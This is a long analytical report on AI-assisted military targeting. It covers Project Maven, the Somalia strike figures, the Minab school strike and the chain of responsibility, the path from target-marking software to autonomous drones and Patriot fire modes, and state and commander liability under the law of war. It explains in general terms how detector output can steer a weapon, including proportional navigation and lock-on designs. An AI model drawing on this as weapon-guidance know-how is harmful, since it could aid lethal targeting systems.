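The software may have mattered mainly because it detected the vehicle at all. Without the cue, the commander might never have known about it, and the three men might have reached home. If the vehicle had carried fighters, the same cue could have saved American lives. Software that detects more vehicles brings more harmless ones, as well as more dangerous ones, to a commander's attention. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that early Maven software detected a hidden person whom human screeners had missed, though more than half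 of its detections were wrong.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. NPR then investigated, and the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Those results might show how the detection reached the commander and whether anyone tried to identify the men before he gave the order.

It is also unclear who built the detector. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists Palantir as the developer. But according to Shabibi, several defence contractors trained Maven's vision models in an effort the Pentagon initially led, while Palantir supplied the platform that combined the feeds. The entry relies on a single news article, so it adds no independent evidence.

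### Somalia before and after Maven

Researchers have to compare many strikes to learn whether vision software makes mistakes more or less common, and Somalia is one of the few places where anybody has tried. Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces there, in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. Airwars compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after.

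When Airwars launched its Somalia database, The Intercept (2020) reported that the group's researchers combine US military statements with local and international news, photographs, videos, social media posts and internal documents obtained by journalists. Airwars therefore does not depend on official admissions. The counts in the following table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

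| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | up by about a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | up by roughly half |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, or 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike. This part of the increase is less certain, because a single strike that kills many civilians can change the average a lot. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is also based on small numbers, with roughly nine such strikes before and a little over 30 after,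 so the difference in that share could easily be due to chance.

The comparison raises two separate questions about Maven, whether it led to more strikes and whether it made each strike more dangerous to civilians. One would expect software meant to find more targets faster to increase the number of strikes, a point Bot Mutiny attributes to The Intercept. More strikes can kill more civilians even if the software is as accurate as the analysts it helps.

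But the rules for approving strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, commanders had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm from each, even without Maven.

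The comparison is even harder because the looser rules applied for roughly the last eight months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, under the same rules, in similar places and against similar targets. They can't do this because the number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes those were.

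The Intercept acknowledges this, and fairly replies to Maven's advocates that there is no evidence for their claims that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the data cannot show whether Maven raised or lowered the toll, since under the looser rules the toll might have risen even further without it. Asked for comment, a Palantir spokesperson said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply gives no figures for Somalia.

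The available information about the early models doesn't settle the matter. Manson reports that their detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. "Detection accuracy" could mean recall or precision, and only poor precision would directly put civilians at risk. The Intercept does not apply these figures to Somalia, which was in one respect familiar terrain, since Maven's first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration with military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there, presumably meaning risks to the US military.

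The death counts are also in dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers the campaign since 2007, puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167 in incidents where Airwars judges the reporting fair or US forces have confirmed the harm. US forces have confirmed five deaths. The 25 and 79 deaths in the comparison add up to 104, more than the lower estimate for the whole campaign, so the November analysis probably includes allegations with weaker support. The comparison can still be sound if Airwars counted the same way in both periods, but the absolute numbers are less certain.

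These totals don't show which step failed. The only well-documented change is that the government replaced a demanding human check at the approval stage with a weaker one. The near-certainty rule had required someone to establish that civilians were absent, which a detector that marks vehicles and fighters does not do.

Investigators who ask about a particular strike may still be unable to establish whether AI had a part in it. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing Central Command's chief technology officer, that computer vision had helped find targets for US strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. A US strike that day killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error, a spokesperson answered that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". Both statements can be true, because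 staff may have found that target by other means, but an outsider would need the target's file to check.

### How a school stayed on a list of military sites

The most detailed account of a failed approval process is about the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, which appears in the satellite photographs that Vals AI used. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. At least 95 other people were reportedly wounded. An Iranian prosecutor gave an official total of 156 dead, down from the 168 that Iranian authorities first reported.

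Bloomberg interviewed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, and the Los Angeles Times published its report as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials spoke anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew. They described an accumulation of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision.

The error began in the US military's main intelligence database, which still classified the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military, when the war started. The land had been part of a Guard compound, and US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Builders then put up walls and separate entrances between the school and the base, apparently by 2017. The school operated openly, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls,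 a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

At least one American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system with no connection to the main database, which informs targeting. So the military had information that could have prompted a correction, but the people choosing targets were unlikely to see it.

In late February, the administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, gave high priority to the Guard's naval division. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, including assessing how each target fit the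 operation's aims. People involved in the investigation said Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes this time.

No public evidence shows that computer vision picked out the school. According to the officials, the site reached Maven as an old database entry. Even if a detector had drawn a box around the building, that would not explain the mistake, because the military already had the site on file. The vision models and the platform are both called Maven, so readers can easily mistake a report that staff relied on Maven for a report that an image detector chose the target. It is also unclear whether software or a person first recommended the site for the first day, because the only description is that it "emerged" as one of the recommended targets.

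In the truck case, the operator could at least look at a current picture. At Minab, the label was years old and predated the decisive change to the site. A recent satellite image beside the entry could have shown the football pitch and the walls to anyone who looked. Software could also have compared old and new images to flag the construction, though a person would still have had to work out what the new building was for.

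### A warning that staff expected from Maven

According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this.

This is an error of omission, like the operator's failure to search a field where no box appeared. The staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, but it is evidence of that only if the software checks for out-of-date entries. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets have out-of-date entries. If the software catches nine of them, only one remains among the targets without a warning. If it doesn't check for old entries, all ten appear without a warning, just like the targets whose entries are current.

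A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying ...", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of Maven's input data. But they added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides.

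The public evidence supports Palantir's reply that its software didn't classify the school as a Guard facility, and nobody has shown that the software malfunctioned. But a program can work as its contract requires and still contribute to a mistake. If it cuts hours of staff work to minutes, staff have fewer chances to open an image or ask how old an entry is. Whether the extra hours would have saved the school is unproven, since staff who worked more slowly in earlier years had also left the entry uncorrected.

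It should also have been possible to prevent the misunderstanding. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them in Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. A plain on-screen notice that nobody had checked an entry since a given date would have made it clear to users that they were not getting recently checked information. The account doesn't establish whether Maven displayed such dates or what was in its training materials.

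A person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some anomalies. The feature could have helped at Minab if the software had had access to the system that held the 2019 note, or to a recent image. It could also encourage staff to check less themselves, and no public test shows how many bad entries it misses.

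### The review that did not take place

Several people normally handle a target before an attack. The Los Angeles Times lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Their approvals add little protection if they all take the site's classification from the same database entry. A lawyer can apply the rules correctly and still approve a strike on a school that the database lists as a Guard facility. The two drones in the earlier example had the same weakness when they both viewed the same tarpaulin.

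The Pentagon had separate civilian-harm teams that looked for civilians near a target, mapped the surroundings and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had built up this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. American personnel had followed an aid worker's white car for about eight hours and mistaken what he was carrying for explosives. Public accounts do not attribute that error to vision software, so people can make this kind of mistake without software marking a target for them.

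Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that staffing across several of them fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. The officials attributed the lack of a review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning.

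A rough calculation shows how much the cuts mattered. If a reviewer needed half an hour to compare each of 1,000 targets with recent images, the work would take 500 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in five days, while one person would need 50. Even one person could have checked a few dozen targets near towns if planners had asked, so an order to strike quickly did not by itself rule out checking the sites where a mistake would kill the most people.

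The officials did not claim that a civilian-harm review would certainly have saved the school. A reviewer who trusted the database might also have approved the site. But evidence of the mistake at Minab had been visible from above for years, which made it much easier to catch than the one at Barisha, where a person would have had to learn who was in a moving vehicle at night. Carefully comparing the Minab database entry with a current image would probably have raised doubts about the entry, and a search for schools in the area could have resolved them.

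The approval that mattered came from people working with a list, and once the missiles were launched there was little chance left to notice a mistake. A launch crew sends a Tomahawk to coordinates from far away and does not normally watch the target. Many of the parents said they had half an hour or less between first hearing that the school was closing and the strike, and Airwars cites accounts of teachers who stayed to get the children out.

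### The official response and the unpublished report

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By early March a preliminary review had found that US responsibility was likely. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. As of June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Guard base. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and on 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", but this doesn't address the charge that it failed to find out what it was targeting.

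The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached a much harsher conclusion in September, reporting that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It found that the failure "went beyond negligence". The investigators also saw reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another American attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

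Both the mission and the officials say that people could have verified the site and did not, but they describe the failure differently. A string of small oversights sounds like negligence, while "beyond negligence" suggests that somebody went ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. The decision to keep the civilian-harm staff out of planning could support the harsher reading if the people who made it understood what checks they were giving up, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

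The Pentagon's report would be the best evidence on this, but it is not public. The full investigation began in March. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In September officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. By November there was still no public sign of its release, and the last published answer from a Pentagon spokesperson was that the strike remained under investigation.

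## How the same software comes to select or engage targets itself

People attacked a vehicle that a detector had found at Barisha and a building that a database had listed at Minab, using weapons separate from those systems. Engineers can also connect a detector directly to a weapon. This requires little change to the detector, but a person may then have less to do before the weapon strikes, and may know less when she acts.

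### From a box to a steering command

The detector that marked the truck produces the position and size of a box, a label and a score, whatever engineers connect it to. Suppose the camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 20 degrees, and the centre of the box is 320 pixels to the right of the picture's centre. The truck is then about 5 degrees to the right of where the camera points. A display uses the position to draw a box. If the software sends the 5 degrees to the camera mount's motors, the camera turns until the truck is in the middle of the picture. If it sends the same number to the flight controls of a drone carrying explosives, the drone turns towards the truck. The drone repeats this correction many times a second until it hits the truck.

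A weapon that always points straight at a moving vehicle ends up chasing it from behind. Many guided weapons therefore use a rule called proportional navigation:

turn rate = N × rate at which the direction to the target changes

N is usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the weapon and the vehicle are on a collision course.

Engineers can also set the software to attack based on the score alone. The 0.9 threshold that keeps weaker detections off the screen can also be a rule to fire at every detection above it. In the earlier search for 50 launchers, that threshold marked 20 launchers and about 10 harmless objects. An operator who confirms 90 per cent of the true marks and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones would approve attacks on 18 launchers and about one harmless object. A weapon that fired at every mark would attack all 20 launchers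 and about 10 harmless objects.

The table sets out five ways to connect a detector:

| Arrangement | Who picks the object | Who starts the attack | Last moment a person can stop it | What that person knows by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking: the software draws a box on a screen | The operator, from what she sees and what the software marks | A commander, who orders a crew to fire | Usually the launch of the separate weapon | The picture, the label and anything else that staff have gathered |
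| Pointing: the software also steers the camera and fills in coordinates | The operator, though the software steers her view | A commander, who orders a crew to fire | Usually the launch of the separate weapon | A closer view of the object and less of its surroundings |
| Lock-on: the weapon homes on an object that the operator selected | The operator | The operator, by switching on the lock | Seconds before impact, or earlier if the link fails | What the live video shows until the link fails |
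| Fire unless stopped | The software | The software, after people have switched it to this mode | The end of a short countdown, or the missile's flight if the crew can abort it | A symbol and a few readings |
| Autonomous selection | The software, within an area and a list of target types that people set | The people who launch the weapon | The launch, if there is no link | The area and the target types, but not the object |

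### Steering the camera and filling in coordinates

A camera that follows the truck by itself frees the operator from working a joystick, but it also determines what she sees. If the software narrows the field of view from 20 degrees to 4, the truck looks larger, but the width of ground in view from three kilometres away shrinks from about 1,060 metres to 210, and the farmhouse down the road is no longer in the picture.

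Automatic coordinates save time and prevent typing errors. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that in a 2024 demonstration in Ukraine, Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, from about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres. It located a battery of Russian air-defence missiles and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The drone's software estimated its own position without relying on satellite navigation, which jamming can block. An error in that estimate could put the target on the wrong building, and an operator who forwards the coordinates with a click may miss a mistake she might have noticed if she had to plot the target on a map herself.

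### Locking on to a selected object

Many of Ukraine's small attack drones carry a camera that shows the pilot the view ahead, and the pilot steers by radio. CSIS describes how VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, takes over the end of such a flight:

1. The pilot enters a code before the mission to enable the targeting function.
2. She flies the drone to the area and searches the video, with an enlarged view in the corner of the screen.
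3. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, a cruise control holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through.
4. She confirms a target by eye and switches on the lock.
5. The drone flies itself to the selected point, and she can make small corrections for as long as the link lasts.

A module from another company, The Fourth Law, uses one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The company's modules cost roughly $70 each, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

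Jamming is the main reason for handing the last stretch of the flight to the software. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot who steers by hand loses control of the drone just before it arrives. A drone that has locked on to its target from farther away can keep going. Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine* describes a combat video in which jamming cut the link after lock-on and the drone still hit its target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 80 kilometres an hour travels 44 to 67 metres.

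Pilots are also scarce, and flying these drones by hand is hard. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 per cent. CSIS puts the success rate with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent, which means one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. These figures come largely from interviews with people who make or use the drones, and the success rates measure whether the drone reached its target, not whether the pilot chose the right one.

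In exchange, the pilot gives up control for the last seconds of the flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cross a jammed zone of 300 metres. If the pilot had locked it on to the farm truck and the driver's children ran out to meet him in that time, she would not see them and could not turn the drone away.

Better tracking software may also weaken the pilot's choice of target. Older software followed a patch of pixels and lost the target in shadow or behind trees. The Fourth Law's software can recognise the target again after losing it, according to the Kyiv Independent. This saves many strikes, but if the software picks up the wrong truck, the drone will fly into one that the pilot never selected.

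Shield AI and a Ukrainian company have tested a longer version of the same idea. A V-BAT photographed a civilian car on a training field and brought back the pictures. A cheap attack drone then used the pictures to find the car with its own camera. Light rain blurred the lens and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered without help. A person had picked the car from the earlier pictures, and in a war somebody could have got into it after they were taken.

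### Firing unless a person objects

Operators have much less time to respond to incoming missiles than to trucks. ARI lists several weapons that have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun that protects ships and the Patriot air-defence system. Patriot uses radar rather than pictures, but its software does a similar job, sorting tracks into types by speed, height and flight path.

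Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few harmless objects fly. Patriot operates lower, among aircraft. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

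During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the failures that contributed to the shootdown. The criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just Iraq's. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered a coded radio query, had failed without the crew knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

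Hawley blames the Army's faith in automatic mode for both shootdowns. In the British account, however, the Patriot crew itself launched the missile at the Tornado, after having about a minute to decide. US Central Command's inquiry also found that the crew fired, in "perceived self-defense" (quoted in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). So this was probably a case of people acting on a wrong label. The ministry adds that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

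The second shootdown came closer to an automatic one. Hawley reconstructs it as follows:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired.
2. Radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile, though no missile was there.
3. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare.
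4. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18.

The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

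US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, nine of them against real missiles. Their precision was 82 per cent, higher than that of most of the hypothetical detectors in the earlier examples. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot destroyed a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 sorties. Almost one engagement in five was still a mistake, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

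The Board wanted operators to have more control, though it accepted that a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that people deciding on each shot could not keep up with such an attack. But a general summed up the job of watching the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks people are also very bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and taking over when it fails.

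Nobody seems to have chosen this arrangement outright. Hawley writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that operators gradually went from controlling the system to supervising it, as engineers added automation to deal with harder threats. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this.

### Choosing the object on arrival

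Some drone software already finds targets before the pilot does. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian drone kit that detects objects and locks on to them from a kilometre away. It recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans. Its maker wants operators to be able to upload a mission to find and attack targets within a zone. The drone would then carry out the mission without communication, using the same detector that now helps a pilot.

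A drone of this kind has no link to jam and sends no signal that could reveal its crew's location. One crew can also launch several at once, which matters to Ukraine because Russia has about three times its manpower. But the Kyiv Independent reported no sign of large-scale autonomy, and said Ukraine would not soon let its long-range drones choose targets because they spend so much time over Russian cities. The computers that small drones can carry are weak, and their software can tell a person from a tank but not a soldier from a civilian. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

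A strike the following summer may have been different. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated and reported in August that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage believed that software had chosen the drone's final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation by an independent Russian news site, gives their evidence:

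- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent radio signals.
- Inside the drones were Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars.
- One computer's memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that, according to the experts, showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

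Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone on a pre-set route doesn't need antennas either, so their absence alone proves little. The case for autonomous selection depends mainly on the code, which has been publicly described by Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. The reporters saw two other drones that had not exploded and photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed that the device was its product. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

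This is good evidence that Russia flies drones equipped to recognise targets by themselves, but weaker evidence that this drone chose its target. The drone hit a wall, so the belief that it was heading for the station's propane tanks is an inference. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that, if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country is testing similar weapons in Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

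The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that human operators had directed the drone towards a particular petrol station. If the experts are right, the software selected only which part of the station to hit. The deaths could have happened without any recognition error, because customers would have been nearby even if the software had correctly identified a propane tank.

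The choice of area matters just as much when the targets are vehicles, because it sets the base rate. Suppose a drone attacks 90 per cent of the military trucks it encounters and 1 per cent of the civilian ones. If half the trucks in the area are military, about 99 per cent of those it attacks will be military. On the country road, where one truck in 100 is military, about 48 per cent will be. The crew that launches the drone can know roughly what traffic to expect, but not that a particular truck is carrying irrigation pipe.

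### Whether a person's action marks the line

The line between decision support and autonomy is clearer if it depends on who or what chooses the object to attack, which is roughly how the Pentagon's directive draws it. The pilot who locks a drone on to a truck is then using decision support, and the crew that launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia was probably using an autonomous weapon. Some people draw the line differently, saying that support software does nothing until a person acts. That test doesn't separate these cases, because people acted in all of them. Somebody programmed the flight to the petrol station, and an officer gave the order that released the interceptor.

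Some cases are still hard to classify. A person picked the car on the training field, but the attack drone had to find it again from pictures. The officer with the Patriot batteries took the action that started the attack, but had not decided to attack anything. The same system can also fall into either category at different times, since a Patriot crew can change modes with a switch. To tell which kind of weapon a unit has, an inspector must therefore find out both what the weapon's software can do and how the unit uses it.

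Others argue that the line between pointing out a target and selecting it is meaningless, because the person only confirms what the software has found. The loss of the Tornado supports this view. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, the system showed them the wrong symbol, and they had been trained to trust it. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that developers and users have claimed to meet the requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

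But even a weak confirmation requirement changes what happens when nobody pays attention. If the operator of the earlier detector, which marked 45 launchers and about 100 harmless objects, never gets to a tenth of the marks, she leaves four or five launchers and about ten harmless objects unreviewed. A system that fires unless she objects attacks all of them, while one that waits for her approval attacks none, though her own side may suffer heavy losses if the launchers fire. Requiring approval can also create a useful delay, as it might have for the Tornado if the crew had used more of their minute.

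After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again in that campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley considers this outcome largely luck, because no more ballistic missiles came and getting permission would often have taken longer than a missile's flight.

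## Who is legally answerable with and without a human decision on the target

An attack could destroy the farm truck by mistake in two ways. In the first, the software flags the truck, the operator reports it, and a commander approves the strike. In the second, a commander sends an autonomous weapon to circle over the same road for two hours and attack any truck it identifies as military. The weapon dives into the farm truck, which nobody on the commander's side has looked at. In both cases, the road is in a country at war with the commander's own, so the rules for wars between states apply.

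Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the school strike at Minab, separates three questions that public debate often confuses: whether an attack broke the law of armed conflict, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is guilty. A state can break the law without any of its soldiers committing a crime, which is common when forces attack the wrong target by mistake.

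Most of the rules come from two treaties. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, governs how states conduct attacks. The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. The United States signed both treaties but ratified neither. It accepts many of the Protocol's rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. It tries its own soldiers under its military code. The ICC claims the power to try Americans for crimes committed on a member state's territory, but the United States rejects that claim.

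### When the state is responsible

A state is internationally responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) applies this test to attacks with and without a human decision on the target. Attribution is easy in both cases because a commander is an organ of the state. The state therefore answers when a commander approves a strike or activates a weapon that selects its own targets, even if the commander exceeded orders, and nobody has to prove that the commander had a guilty mind.

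It is harder to say whether there was a breach. Pacholska imagines a military base guarded by an automatic defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack approach after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and the system flags them as a threat. In her first version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm hostile intent, and he authorises fire. In her second, the system fires by itself.

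Pacholska argues that if the commander in the first version could have taken no further precaution, he made an honest and reasonable mistake and the state breached no obligation, whether the error began with the software or with the sentries. In the second version nobody verified the target, so the state is responsible for the commander's decision to use such a weapon. A human approval can therefore relieve a state of responsibility it would have borne if the weapon had acted alone, even though the same villagers die in both versions.

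She acknowledges that there is little legal support for excusing honest mistakes. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shells had destroyed civilian property, but found no sign that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described the rule of distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. The United States, Israel and New Zealand take a similar position. Other scholars think the rule is objective, a view also taken in Just Security. On this view, the target must actually be a military objective, and a sincere but negligent belief that it is one does not make the strike lawful. The two camps disagree only about reasonable mistakes, and both would find a breach if the commander skipped a check he could have made.

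Pacholska's second version covers only "fully autonomous" weapons, by which she means weapons that can change their own rules of operation, and she notes that none exists. The weapon over the country road only follows a target profile, so it doesn't meet that definition. If its commander studied the traffic before launching it, the state could also argue that he did verify the target, as far as anyone can in advance.

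Governments often compensate victims without accepting legal liability. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without accepting liability. Pacholska warns against treating such payments as evidence that an attack was lawful, because states also make them to victims of obvious violations.

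### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. "Feasible" means practicable given the circumstances, including the time and equipment available. The attackers must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States accepts the duty to verify as customary law.

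After the cue, the commander could have told the operator to wait for a view from the side, asked for another sensor or called a unit near the farm. If the truck threatened nobody in the next few minutes and the drone had fuel, these checks were feasible, and a score of 0.87 did not excuse him from making them. The ICRC considers that a commander who relies solely on one system's output is unlikely to have met his duty to assess the available information. The operator's minute of looking helps meet that duty, but less than a separate source would. The same is true of Pacholska's sentries, who looked at the villagers because the system had flagged them.

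Whether a commander can reasonably trust a cue depends on what he knows about the software. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele points out that a commander who receives intelligence from others must already judge how reliable it is. She argues that this duty extends to the software that processes the intelligence, and that having a human decision-maker does not fulfil it. On the country road, a score of 0.87 meant only about a 6 per cent chance that the truck was military, and a commander who took the score at face value had not judged its reliability.

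Trusting the detector could be reasonable in other situations. Suppose rockets have just come from a stretch of road that civilians left days ago, tests in similar terrain showed that 19 in 20 of the detector's marks were correct, and the launcher will be gone in three minutes. A commander who acts on the cue after a quick look at the picture has probably done what was feasible, even if the vehicle turns out to be a water tanker. Under the Rendulic rule, commanders are judged on how things looked to them at the time. The rule is named after a German general whom American judges acquitted in 1948 of needless destruction in Norway, because they accepted that he had honestly believed Soviet troops were about to arrive. It protects commanders less than it seems to, because article 57 also covers information they did not have but could have obtained.

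Gbele's duty is hard for one officer to carry out during an operation. He can't test a detector himself, and he may never have seen its error rates for pickup trucks or snow. If his headquarters has those figures and does not pass them on, it is largely responsible for the failure to take feasible precautions.

The commander has to make his legal assessment before activating the autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun describe the worry that this assessment will be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. For example, a road that was empty at dawn may be full of farmers by eight. The assessment also depends on where the weapon is used. In the earlier example, 99 per cent of the trucks that the weapon attacked were military where half the traffic was military, but on the country road only 48 per cent were military. A commander who knew the traffic on that road could hardly claim to have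 verified that his target was military.

But 48 per cent is not too low under any legal rule. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that states have never agreed on how often a weapon may be wrong before it counts as indiscriminate.

### Weapon reviews and display-only software

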